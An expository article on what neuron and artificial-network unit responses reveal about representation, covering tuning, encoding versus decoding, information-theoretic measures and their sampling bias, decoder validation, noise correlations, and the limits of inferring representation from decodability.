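# What the Responses of Neurons and Network Units Reveal About What They Represent

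## Units, responses and the kinds of claim made about them

Neuroscientists who study perception and computer scientists who study the internals of artificial neural networks often run the same kind of experiment. They present many inputs, record what one small part of the system does each time, and try to say what that part represents. A *unit* is either one neuron in a brain, such as a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, or one hidden element of an artificial network, such as an image classifier or a language model. Each hidden element outputs a single number. A unit's *response* is what it does on one presentation of an input.

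Such an experiment may let a researcher predict the input from the recorded responses, sometimes very accurately. It may instead let the researcher say what a particular unit means, for instance that it stands for faces or for rightward motion. Accurate prediction alone does not justify a claim about what a unit means, although it is easy to assume that it does.

### What a researcher records

A neuron's output is a series of brief electrical pulses, called spikes. The spikes of one neuron look much alike, so researchers mostly ignore their shape and count how many occur in a fixed window, typically a few hundred milliseconds long. This count is the neuron's response. It leaves out the exact timing of the spikes, which carries additional information in some parts of the nervous system.

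A neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes every time a stimulus is repeated. If a monkey watches the same field of dots drift to the right on twenty trials, one neuron might fire 12 spikes on the first trial, 7 on the second and 15 on the third. This variation in the neuron's response to the same stimulus is called *trial-to-trial variability*. Noise in the cells and shifts in arousal and motivation all contribute to it. Experimenters repeat each stimulus many times because of this variability.

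Averaging over the repeats gives the neuron's typical response to each stimulus, and the neuron's *tuning* is how this average depends on some variable. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that the firing of many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, depended on the edge's angle. Each of these neurons fires most at a preferred angle and less at angles further from it, so its tuning curve is bell-shaped. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, call tuning curves a useful first-order description but warn against mistaking them for the mechanism. A neuron's firing also depends on what surrounds the stimulus, what came before it and what the rest of the network is doing, and a tuning curve for one variable leaves these out.

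An artificial unit is simpler to record from. It typically adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number, the activation, is the response. Running the trained network again on the same input, with any deliberate randomness switched off, gives the same activation apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no trial-to-trial variability to average away. In a language model, a unit's activation at a given word usually depends on all the text before it, so the same word in two different sentences counts as two different inputs.

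### Encoding and decoding

There are two ways to describe the link between stimulus and response. *Encoding* describes how probable each response is given a stimulus, P(response | stimulus). A tuning curve summarises this distribution by its average for each stimulus. *Decoding* describes how probable each stimulus is given a response, P(stimulus | response).

The two are easy to confuse, and the numbers can be far apart. Take an imaginary neuron that fires ten or more spikes on 80% of trials with rightward motion and on 20% of trials with leftward motion. Those percentages describe encoding. To decode, one needs Bayes' rule:

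P(stimulus | response) = P(response | stimulus) × P(stimulus) / P(response)

If half the trials show rightward motion, a count of ten or more indicates rightward motion with probability 80%. If only one trial in ten does, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), about 31%, and leftward is the better guess. The neuron responds to each stimulus in the same way in both cases, so what a response indicates depends on the mix of stimuli the experimenter chose.

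A single neuron's response can be ambiguous even without noise. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a neuron tuned to orientation may respond equally to two edges tilted by the same angle to either side of its preferred orientation. The response of a second neuron with a different preferred orientation can distinguish the two. This is the simplest reason to decode from several neurons together.

For an artificial unit, P(response | stimulus) is concentrated on a single value when the stimulus is one exact input. When the stimulus is a category, the response varies. Different photographs of dogs produce different activations in the same unit, as do different photographs of cats, and the two ranges may overlap. Uncertainty about the category then comes from the variety of the inputs, and in a neuron it also comes from noise.

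### Five claims about one neuron

The middle temporal area, or MT, is a region of the primate visual cortex whose neurons respond preferentially to motion in particular directions. Suppose a researcher has recorded from an MT neuron that fires most when dots drift to the right. At least five claims are available, each of which commits the researcher to more than the one before:

1. The neuron's response carries information about the direction of motion.

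2. A simple decoder can read the direction out.

3. The neuron has a short, accurate description: it fires for rightward motion, and less the further the direction turns away from that.

4. The monkey's brain uses the information.

5. The neuron represents the direction of motion.

Carrying information is a weak requirement. A response carries information about the direction if the two are statistically dependent, so that seeing the spike count reduces uncertainty about the direction (the size of the reduction, in bits, is the *mutual information*). Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a theorem to show how weak the requirement is. Along a causal chain, later stages can keep or lose information about the source but cannot add to it. The retina therefore had all the information about motion that MT received through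 the eyes, so finding such information in MT does not distinguish MT from the retina.

They differ in format, which is why the second claim requires a *simple* decoder. This is usually a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the responses with a threshold. Pohl and colleagues give the usual rationale, which is that a single downstream neuron could plausibly do much the same, so the next stage could pick up linearly decodable information in one step. Our one neuron and a threshold may be enough to tell right from left, but not to tell apart directions all round the circle, because the neuron responds alike to directions on either side of its preferred one. The claim then has to be about a group of neurons. In both cases, the decoder shows what a later stage could read, but not whether any later stage does.

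A short description of a neuron, such as "fires for rightward motion", is about that one unit, and to be accurate it must hold for every input the unit might meet, including those nobody has tried. The description can fail because the neuron also fires for something else, such as a flash of light, or because it stays silent for some rightward motion, perhaps when the dots move slowly. A decoder trained on one set of drifting dots might work perfectly even if the description fails in both ways.

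Correlations alone cannot establish that the brain uses a neuron's responses, because that is a causal claim. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that picks up activity spilling over from a neighbour. Its responses would correlate with the stimulus and with the animal's choice without contributing to the choice. There is causal evidence for MT. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated MT neurons that shared a preferred direction, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Other researchers found that chemical lesions of MT specifically impaired monkeys' perception of motion.

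The five claims are ordered from least to most demanding, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a brain can use information spread over thousands of neurons even if none of them has a short description. It is also possible to describe a neuron neatly when nothing downstream depends on that neuron.

### Single neurons and populations

Whether anyone should make such claims about single units is an old dispute. The idea on one side is the *grandmother cell*, a neuron that responds only to one specific and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Jerry Lettvin, who worked on the frog's visual system at MIT, introduced it as a joke around 1969, as Gross recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). In the story Lettvin told his class, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is shown in a photograph, in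 caricature or upside down. He destroys them in a patient, who afterwards remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. The fictional surgeon's method was sound, because he checked that the cells responded to only one thing, however it was shown, then removed them and looked for a specific loss.

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. Gross and colleagues soon found neurons in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively to faces and hands. Most of the face cells did not meet the strict definition, however, because even the most selective usually fired somewhat to a variety of faces.

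In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow set out the case for explaining perception through single neurons in five "dogmas". First, understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller. Second, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as it can. Third, each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, and experience and development match these features to patterns that recur in the input. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each standing for an event about as complex as those that words name. Fifth, a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

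If Barlow was right, high-level neurons can be described briefly, often in one word, and a researcher who finds that word has found what the neuron contributes to perception. The dogma about firing rates goes further by treating the rate as a measure of P(stimulus | response). As the imaginary neuron above shows, this probability changes with how common the feature is, even when the neuron's behaviour stays the same.

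Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018), this was because perceptions overlap, and a cell reserved for a single perception would isolate it from similar ones. Barlow proposed "cardinal" cells, several of which would be active for any one perception. The name plays on William James's "pontifical" cell, an imagined single neuron to which consciousness attaches, because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous.

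The other side of the dispute holds that neurons use a *population code*. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual models, in which each neuron responds to a range of inputs and the joint response of many neurons carries the information. In Gross's illustration, one cell responds to a grandmother's wrinkles, another to white hair, another to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies one grandmother. A similar idea in work on artificial networks is the *distributed representation*, in which a pattern over several units stands for a concept and each unit helps represent several concepts.

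Findings that fit poorly with the single-neuron view helped shift opinion away from it. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* points to the motor cortex, where neurons were found to be tuned to both the path of a movement and the force in the muscles, and where the correlation between a cell's activity and the movement did not stay fixed. Another review, *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, argues that if single neurons carried what we perceive, we would expect their responses to the same stimulus to vary less from trial to trial. That argument seems weaker, because a hundred noisy neurons with identical tuning would give a steady average, and each could still be described in one line.

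According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety (2024)*, instruments that record many neurons at once also helped make the population view popular. By 2019 Saxena and Cunningham were writing of a "neural population doctrine", and *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling (2024)* notes that cognitive neuroscientists later adopted the phrase.

A population analysis does not determine how the individual neurons are tuned. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning of individual neurons fixes the geometry of the population's responses, meaning the distances between the response patterns for different stimuli, but that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. Two brain areas could therefore support equally good decoding even if only one of them consists of neurons whose tuning is easy to describe.

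### What "represent" means to those who use it

Ritchie and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition of representation, which they take to match usage in the relevant parts of neuroscience. A representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system on the basis of that information. Tree rings don't meet this definition because, although they carry information about a tree's age, nothing in the tree uses it.

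The stimulation experiment in MT fits this definition fairly well. The electrode produced activity that the dots on the screen had not caused, and the monkeys' reports erred toward the direction the neurons were tuned to. We would expect that error if the rest of the brain relies on this activity for information about motion. But the experimenters stimulated a group of neurons, so the evidence better supports the claim that the group represents direction than the claim that any single neuron does.

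Pohl and colleagues break the notion into four dimensions. Here, *s* stands for the feature of interest, *r* for the response, *n* for other features, H for uncertainty in bits and I for mutual information. A vertical bar again means "given".

- Sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.

- Specificity, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the response's own variation that the feature explains.

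- Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), is high when the other features explain little of the variation that remains once the feature of interest is fixed.

- Functionality is the use of the response further on in the brain. It has no such formula, because it is a causal relation.

Sensitivity and specificity, which mean something different here than in diagnostic testing, can differ greatly for the same unit. Suppose dots move in one of eight equally likely directions, so that H(s) is 3 bits, and a noiseless unit fires only for rightward motion. Its response has an entropy of about 0.54 bits, all of which the direction explains, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is only 0.54 / 3, or 0.18. The unit's response has a very clear meaning, but someone using it to decode the direction would do badly. If the feature of interest is instead whether the motion is rightward, both scores are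 1.

The scores also depend on which features the experimenter thought to include. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter searching for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that turns red when ripe. Activity that responds only to colour will look sensitive to ripeness. The experimenter can discover the mistake by switching to a variety that can be ripe while green, because the response carries no information about ripeness when colour is held fixed. The framework makes clear which relation a given experiment has tested, but it does not rank one dimension above another as evidence.

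Scientists are less sure of the word "represent" than their papers suggest. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Participants read short accounts of experiments in which, for example, a neuron or a brain area responded to faces, then rated six descriptions of the result on a seven-point scale. The neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the brain was "responding to" or "processing" the faces, and that it carried information about them. For "representing", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two camps, so this looks more like shared uncertainty than disagreement. Yet a very large majority of the same people said that cognition involves representations.

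Whether the account described a single neuron or a whole area made very little difference. Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the response was to faces alone rather than to both faces and houses, but this had no clear effect on neuroscientists. Placing the area in a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on the use of the word, although use by the system is half of Ritchie and colleagues' definition. Neuroscientists and psychologists were also unwilling to say that an area that normally responds to faces had misrepresented a house when it once responded to one. Most philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent is not a representation.

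Some of the undecided answers may reflect reasonable caution, since a brief vignette leaves out much that a careful scientist would want to know. For example, the scenario about function described the area's connections to a network, but not an experiment in which silencing the area made face recognition fail. Such evidence might have led more people to take a position.

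## Measuring and decoding the information in noisy responses

The scientists in Favela and Machery's survey were undecided about the word "represents", but they accepted the weaker claim that a brain response can carry information about a stimulus. From a table of every unit's response on every trial, researchers can calculate how many bits the responses carry about the stimulus. They can also fit a decoder and count how often it identifies the stimulus correctly. Both figures can be badly wrong when there are few trials, so researchers spend much of their effort checking them.

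### Entropy and mutual information

Before anyone looks at the response, there is some uncertainty about which stimulus appeared. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The sum runs over all the stimuli in the set. For a set of K stimuli, the entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ K. Ince, Panzeri and Schultz (2015), in *Summary of Information Theoretic Quantities*, illustrate the measure with a die under a cup. An observer who knows nothing about the roll has log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, of uncertainty. Someone then peeks and reports that the number is even. Three possibilities remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so the report conveyed exactly 1 bit.

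A neuron's response plays the part of the person who peeks, except that it is usually less reliable. The mutual information between stimulus and response is the average drop in uncertainty:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains once the response is known, averaged over all responses according to how often each occurs. The mutual information also equals H(R) − H(R | S), the total variability of the response minus the variability that remains when the stimulus stays the same. For a neuron, H(R | S) measures trial-to-trial variability.

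A neuron might fire on 80% of trials with stimulus A and 20% of trials with stimulus B, where A and B are equally likely. The entropy of the stimulus is 1 bit. If the neuron fires, the probability of A is 0.8 and that of B is 0.2, so the remaining entropy is 0.722 bits. If it does not fire, the probabilities swap and the remaining entropy is the same. The neuron's response therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the stimulus.

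The number of bits does not rise in proportion to accuracy. For two equally likely stimuli and errors that are equally common in both directions, 50% correct corresponds to 0 bits, 80% to 0.28, 94% to about 0.67 and 100% to 1.

Mutual information is above zero whenever the response depends on the stimulus in any way. A neuron might fire five spikes on average for both stimulus A and stimulus B but vary far more from trial to trial with B. Its tuning curve would be flat, yet a count of zero or twelve would suggest B, so the mutual information would be above zero.

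### From responses to a guess

A Bayesian decoder applies Bayes' rule to the response on a single trial and picks the most probable stimulus:

ŝ = the stimulus s for which P(r | s) × P(s) is largest

The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every stimulus, so the decoder doesn't need to compute it. If the probabilities are right, no other decoding rule makes fewer errors on average.

With the single neuron above, this decoder guesses A when the neuron fires and B when it does not, and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose there are five such neurons and that they are independent, meaning that once the stimulus is fixed, whether one of them fires has no bearing on whether the others do. Each neuron that fires multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each silent neuron divides them by 4. If three fire and two are silent, the odds are 4 to 1 for A. The best rule is therefore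 a majority vote, which is right whenever at least three of the five neurons point the right way:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

So five neurons that are each right 80% of the time are together right 94.2% of the time. The rule changes if the stimuli are not equally common. When only one trial in ten shows A, the odds of A start at 1 to 9. Three firing neurons raise them only to 4 to 9, so B is still the better guess. Four must fire before A becomes the better guess.

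Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into addition. The Bayesian decoder for these neurons then compares a weighted sum of their responses with a threshold, which makes it a linear decoder. All five neurons get the same weight because they are equally reliable. A neuron that fired on 60% of A trials and 40% of B trials would get less than a third of that weight.

Experimenters don't know P(r | s) and never have enough trials to estimate it for every combination of responses across many neurons, so they use simpler methods. A *naive Bayes* decoder estimates each neuron's probabilities separately and multiplies them, as if the neurons were independent. Other linear decoders don't estimate probabilities, and instead use weights chosen directly to separate the responses to one stimulus from the responses to another. A nearest-neighbour decoder gives each new trial the label of the most similar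 recorded trial. These methods can give different results on the same data, and a poor result from one may be due more to its assumptions than to the neurons.

### Testing a decoder on new trials

A decoder with many adjustable weights can fit noise. Suppose a researcher records 100 neurons on 50 trials and labels the trials A or B by tossing a coin. A linear decoder can almost always find weights that sort all 50 trials correctly, even though the labels are unrelated to the responses. On new trials, it would be right about half the time.

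*Cross-validation* guards against this. The researcher fits the decoder on some of the trials, the training set, and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set. Usually this is repeated with different splits until every trial has been tested once. The *leave-one-out* version tests one trial at a time and trains the decoder on all the others, which helps when there are few trials because nearly all of them can be used for training.

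The test trials must also be independent of the training trials, which is easy to get wrong with continuous recordings. When 29 patients with electrodes in their brains watched the film *500 Days of Summer*, researchers tried to decode from 2,286 neurons whether the character Summer was on screen. They scored the decoder on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.99 when they assigned frames to the training and test sets at random, but 0.31 when they kept at least 32 seconds of film between the two sets. Each sample contained 1.6 seconds of spikes around a frame, so under the random split many test samples consisted largely of spikes that were also in the training samples.

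Test data can also leak into the analysis before any decoder is fitted. In the film experiment, the researchers ranked the neurons by usefulness and decoded from the best ones. When the ranking used test data, the apparent score nearly doubled.

An accuracy means little until it is compared with chance. For K equally common stimuli, chance is 1/K. With n independent test trials and a chance level of p, the probability of exactly k correct guesses by luck is

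P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Summing this from the observed number of correct guesses to n gives the probability of doing at least that well by luck. With two stimuli and 20 test trials, a decoder guessing at random gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so 70% correct is weak evidence. If the stimuli are not equally common, 1/K is the wrong benchmark. At least one person was visible in about 95% of the film's frames, so a decoder that always guessed "person" would have been right about 95% of the time. A *permutation test* is safer. The researcher scrambles the labels many times, repeats the analysis each time, and checks how often the decoder does as well as it did with the real labels.

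A *confusion matrix* shows which stimuli a decoder mistakes for which others, which accuracy alone does not. It has a row for each stimulus shown and a column for each stimulus guessed, and each cell holds the share of that row's trials that received that guess. Correct guesses lie on the diagonal. A decoder guessing at random among K stimuli fills every cell with about 1/K.

Two decoders with equal accuracy can have very different confusion matrices. Suppose the stimuli are four equally common pictures, two of Anna and two of Ben. One decoder always identifies the right person but picks at random between that person's two pictures. The other picks the right picture half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. Both are correct 50% of the time, but the mutual information between the picture shown and the picture guessed is 1 bit for the first decoder and 0.21 bits for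 the second. The first decoder's errors are informative because even its wrong guesses are pictures of the right person.

### Decoding pictures from the human temporal lobe

Real recordings have produced a pattern much like that of the first decoder. Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes implanted for clinical reasons, which gives researchers a rare chance to record single neurons in the human brain. In *Decoding Visual Inputs From Multiple Neurons in the Human Temporal Lobe* (2007), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues showed these patients pictures and recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

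In one session, a decoder used the responses of 19 simultaneously recorded units to identify which of 32 pictures the patient had seen on each trial. It was right 35.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% expected by chance (p < 10⁻⁴⁹). All 32 pictures had evoked responses in that session, so this accuracy does not estimate how well the same units would identify pictures chosen at random.

Each responsive unit carried about 0.25 bits on average. Identifying one of 32 equally common pictures takes 5 bits, so doing so would require about twenty such units even if none duplicated another's information. Most of the information came from about four spikes per neuron, fired between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Leaving out the unresponsive units did not affect accuracy. Across sessions, which averaged 7.8 units, performance rose linearly with the number of units.

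The decoder could identify which person or object was in the picture but could not distinguish different pictures of the same person. This suggests that the units' responses depended on who was shown and hardly at all on the details of the photograph. However, a failure to decode is harder to interpret than a success. Experiments of this kind typically showed each picture only six times, which is too few to detect a small difference between two responses.

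Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, repeated the comparison with 30 presentations of each stimulus. Of the 450 units they recorded, 35 responded to at least one person. They first used a naive Bayes decoder to predict, from the spike counts of one unit at a time, whether the stimulus belonged to a person the unit responded to. It succeeded for 33 of the 35 units. They then used the decoder to identify which picture the patient had seen, among those that evoked a response, and it beat chance for only 7 units. For one unit that responded to three pictures of the same Argentine celebrity, the decoder was right 30% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

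The larger number of trials makes this failure more convincing. It still doesn't rule out small differences, which a later stage could detect by adding up weak cues from many units, even if each unit's cue is useless alone. The decoder also used only spike counts. Rey and colleagues checked timing separately. The delay before the response differed significantly in just 8% of pairs of pictures of the same person, but in 44% of pairs made up of a picture and the person's written name.

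### What a decoder leaves behind

A decoder can lose information but cannot add any. The spikes pass through two steps before a guess comes out, since the researcher first reduces them to a summary such as a count, f(R), and the decoder then reduces the summary to a guess, Ŝ. The *data-processing inequality*, the theorem about causal chains that Pohl and colleagues applied to the retina and MT, gives

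I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; f(R)) ≤ I(S; R)

The five neurons above show how information is lost at the second step. Together, their responses carry 0.764 bits about whether the stimulus was A or B, but the majority vote carries only 0.681. The vote is the best possible guess, but it discards the size of the majority. The odds for A are 1,024 to 1 if all five neurons fire and 4 to 1 if only three do, but the decoder outputs "A" in both cases.

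With more than two stimuli, a single guess also discards information about how likely the other stimuli are. For example, a visual neuron might fire at a low rate for a banana, a middling rate for a pear and a high rate for an apple. A pear is the best guess whether the response is slightly above or slightly below the neuron's average for pears, but the higher response makes a banana very unlikely, while the lower one makes an apple very unlikely. The decoder outputs "pear" in both cases. If a second neuron ruled out pears, someone with the original response could tell which of the other two fruits to choose, but someone with only the decoder's output could not.

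In practice, some decoders lose more information than others. In 1999, Robertson and colleagues studied cells in the monkey brain that track the direction the head points. A Bayesian decoder recovered about 95% of the information in the cells' responses. A simpler method, which adds up the cells' preferred directions weighted by their firing, recovered less.

The measured information, and therefore the loss at the first step, depends on what the researcher counts as the response. *Applications of Information Theory to Analysis of Neural Data* (Schultz, Ince and Panzeri, 2015) describes neurons in the rat's thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex, that respond to whisker movements. When the researchers divided the spike trains into shorter and shorter time bins, the measured information kept rising until the bins were half a millisecond long, the limit of their equipment. Counting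 spikes over a longer window would have missed much of this information.

Above-chance decoding on properly separated test trials therefore shows that the responses contain the information, but decoding at chance does not show that the information is absent.

### Why few trials inflate the number of bits

Calculating mutual information without a decoder requires the probabilities P(r | s), which researchers have to estimate from a limited number of trials. The obvious method is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The resulting *plug-in* estimate of mutual information is too high on average.

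For example, a neuron that ignores the stimulus and fires on half of all trials carries no information about it. If a researcher runs four trials with A and four with B, and the neuron happens to fire on three of the A trials and one of the B trials, the plug-in estimate is 0.19 bits. The estimate is also 0.19 bits if the neuron fires on one A trial and three B trials. Any chance difference in firing between A and B raises the estimate above zero, and the estimate can never be negative, so averaging over many such neurons does not remove the error.

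In 1995, Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average size of this bias and proposed subtracting it. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give its leading term:

bias ≈ [Σ (Rₛ − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2)

N is the total number of trials, Rₛ is the number of different responses that stimulus s can evoke, and R is the number of different responses possible across all stimuli. The sum runs over the stimuli. With eight stimuli, eleven possible spike counts (0 to 10) and 100 trials per stimulus, the bias is about 0.06 bits. With 20 trials per stimulus, the formula gives 0.32 bits, more than the average responsive unit carried in the temporal lobe study. With so few trials, the formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every possible response has occurred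 many times.

The plug-in bias depends mostly on the number of trials per stimulus relative to the number of possible responses. Ince and colleagues simulated eight neurons that each either fired or did not, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible joint responses. The bias became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus, or 32 for each possible response. Each additional neuron doubles the number of possible responses, so the required number of trials soon becomes impossible to collect.

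This bias can also favour the wrong theory. Many different patterns of spike times can give the same spike count, so describing responses by their timing allows many more possible responses than describing them by their count, and produces a larger bias. An uncorrected analysis could show information rising with finer time bins, as it did in the thalamus, even if the timing of the spikes carried no information.

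One correction is to subtract the value given by the formula above. This requires an estimate of how many responses are possible, and counting only those that occurred gives too low a number. Another correction, *quadratic extrapolation*, calculates the information from all the trials, from halves and from quarters, then fits the curve I + a/N + b/N² to the results. The fitted I is the value expected with unlimited data. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek method uses Bayesian inference with a prior designed to spread probability evenly over the possible values of the entropy. It often does better but takes more computation.

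In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining one of these corrections with a shuffling procedure when analyzing several neurons at once. The procedure adds and subtracts terms that would cancel exactly with unlimited data but remove most of the bias when data are limited. They found that the combined estimate was unbiased even when the number of trials per stimulus only equaled the number of possible responses. For the eight simulated neurons, that means 256 trials per stimulus instead of about 8,000.

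Bias correction makes the estimate more variable from one experiment to the next, so Ince and colleagues advise using the plug-in value when the only question is whether a response depends on the stimulus at all. A permutation test accounts for the bias in that case, because estimates from the scrambled data have the same bias.

Direct estimates for more than about ten neurons were still not feasible in 2009, even with these corrections. Researchers with larger recordings usually decode the stimuli first and calculate the mutual information from the confusion matrix, which has only K² cells for K stimuli, however many neurons they recorded. This gives a lower bound on the information in the responses, by the data-processing inequality. They still have to correct for bias, because a confusion matrix based on few trials also contains chance patterns.

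### When neurons share their noise

The majority vote worked well because the five neurons made their errors independently, but real neurons often do not. A change in arousal, for instance, can raise the firing of many neurons on the same trial. Two neurons' *noise correlation* is the correlation between their responses across repeats of the same stimulus. Their *signal correlation* is the correlation between their average responses across different stimuli, and it is high when their tuning is similar.

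Averaging over neurons removes only the noise they do not share. If n neurons with the same tuning each have noise variance σ², and every pair has noise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

When the noise in identically tuned neurons is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging the responses of a hundred of them cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single neuron's. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between each pair, averaging a hundred cuts it only to about a ninth, and no number of neurons can cut it below a tenth. The full benefit of averaging therefore depends on the noise being nearly independent.

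Shared noise can also help decoding. If one neuron prefers A and another prefers B, a decoder can use the difference between their responses, and a fluctuation that raises both cancels out. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, describe a general pattern in which noise correlations reduce information when they have the same sign as the signal correlations and increase it when the signs are opposite.

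To find out whether noise correlations increase or limit the information in a recording, researchers shuffle the trials. They take all the trials of one stimulus and randomly reorder each neuron's responses separately, so neuron 1's response from the first trial might be paired with neuron 2's response from the fifty-seventh. This removes the noise correlations but keeps each neuron's set of responses to that stimulus the same. If the shuffled data carry more information than the real data, the correlations were limiting it. In a variant of the test, researchers fit a decoder on shuffled trials and test it on real ones to measure how much it loses by ignoring the correlations.

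In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) applied the test to the visual cortex of mice. The mice watched faint striped patterns drift in one of eight directions while the researchers recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at once. The researchers then used a linear decoder to tell two directions apart. They measured its performance by *Fisher information*, which here reflects how far apart the average responses to the two directions are relative to the noise. Fisher information is not measured in bits, and it adds up across independent groups of neurons.

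In the shuffled data, Fisher information increased linearly as the researchers added neurons. In the real data, each additional neuron added less than the one before, and the total was lower in every dataset. Percent correct would not have shown this difference, because it levels off near 100% in both cases.

To estimate what would happen with more neurons, Kafashan and colleagues fitted the curve

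I(N) = 1 / [1/(cN) + 1/I∞]

Here c is the information each neuron adds when the group is small, N is the number of neurons, and I∞ is the ceiling. They concluded that some tens of thousands of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in that area would hold 95% of the information about direction. This extrapolates far beyond the data from about 330 neurons, so the finding that information grows ever more slowly as neurons are added is much firmer than the estimate of the ceiling.

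About a third of the neurons had no noticeable tuning to the stimulus, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because a neuron can improve decoding even if it doesn't respond to the stimulus. If an untuned neuron shares noise with a tuned one, a decoder can use the untuned neuron to estimate the noise in the tuned neuron's response and subtract it.

Researchers who pool neurons from different sessions or people, as in the film experiment, cannot measure the noise those neurons would have shared. Their data resemble shuffled data and may overstate the information that the same number of neurons in one brain would carry. The temporal lobe decoder did no better when it took correlations into account, but this is weak evidence about larger groups, because each session had about eight units and the effect of shared noise grows with the number of neurons.

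Correlations that limit the information in a population of neurons may still help transmit it. Koren and Panzeri review recordings from the mouse cortex in which such correlations were stronger on trials where the animal made the correct choice. Their explanation is that a receiving neuron adds up its inputs over only a short time, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire. In their model, correlated inputs carry less information about the stimulus, but the receiving neuron can pass on more of it, so more information in one population does not guarantee that more reaches the next.

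### What a number of bits leaves open

The number of bits, like the best guess, depends on how often each stimulus appears. The neuron that fires on 80% of A trials and 20% of B trials carries 0.278 bits when the two stimuli are equally common, but 0.105 bits when A appears on one trial in ten. It also depends on the number of stimuli, since no response can carry more than 1 bit about two pictures or more than 5 bits about 32. Comparing the bits of two neurons from different experiments makes sense only if the experimenters used similar stimuli in similar proportions.

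The number also leaves open which property of the stimuli the neuron responds to, as in the case of the apples that redden as they ripen. For features that overlap only partly, Ince and colleagues recommend the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the response depends on one feature when the other is held fixed:

I(R; S₁ | S₂) = H(R | S₂) − H(R | S₁, S₂)

If S₁ is colour and S₂ is ripeness, positive conditional information shows that the response depends on colour even among equally ripe apples. But if every ripe apple in the set is red and every unripe one is green, fixing the ripeness also fixes the colour. The conditional information is then zero, whether we condition on ripeness or on colour.

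In artificial networks, the number of bits a unit carries about its input can be almost meaningless. If 1,000 images produce 1,000 different activations in a unit without noise, the unit carries about 10 bits about which image it received, the maximum for a set of that size. This could be true of nearly every unit, even in an untrained network with random weights. Researchers therefore usually measure how well a simple decoder can recover an image's category from the activations.

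Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so relabeling the stimuli doesn't change it. For example, two neurons might be tested with eight equally common directions of motion. The first fires most for rightward motion and less as the direction turns further from it. The second has the same eight spike-count distributions, but randomly reassigned among the directions. Both neurons carry the same number of bits about direction, and a Bayesian decoder identifies the direction equally accurately from either, even though only the first neuron's tuning can be described in a sentence.

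## Why decodable information may not be what the system represents

Although a decoder's accuracy reveals little about a neuron's tuning, neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as evidence of what a brain area represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the *decoder's dictum*: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false but that many scientists rely on it. In 2005, for example, Hung and colleagues decoded the identity and category of objects from neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex about 125 milliseconds after the objects appeared. They presented the method as a way to characterise the information "represented" in a cortical area.

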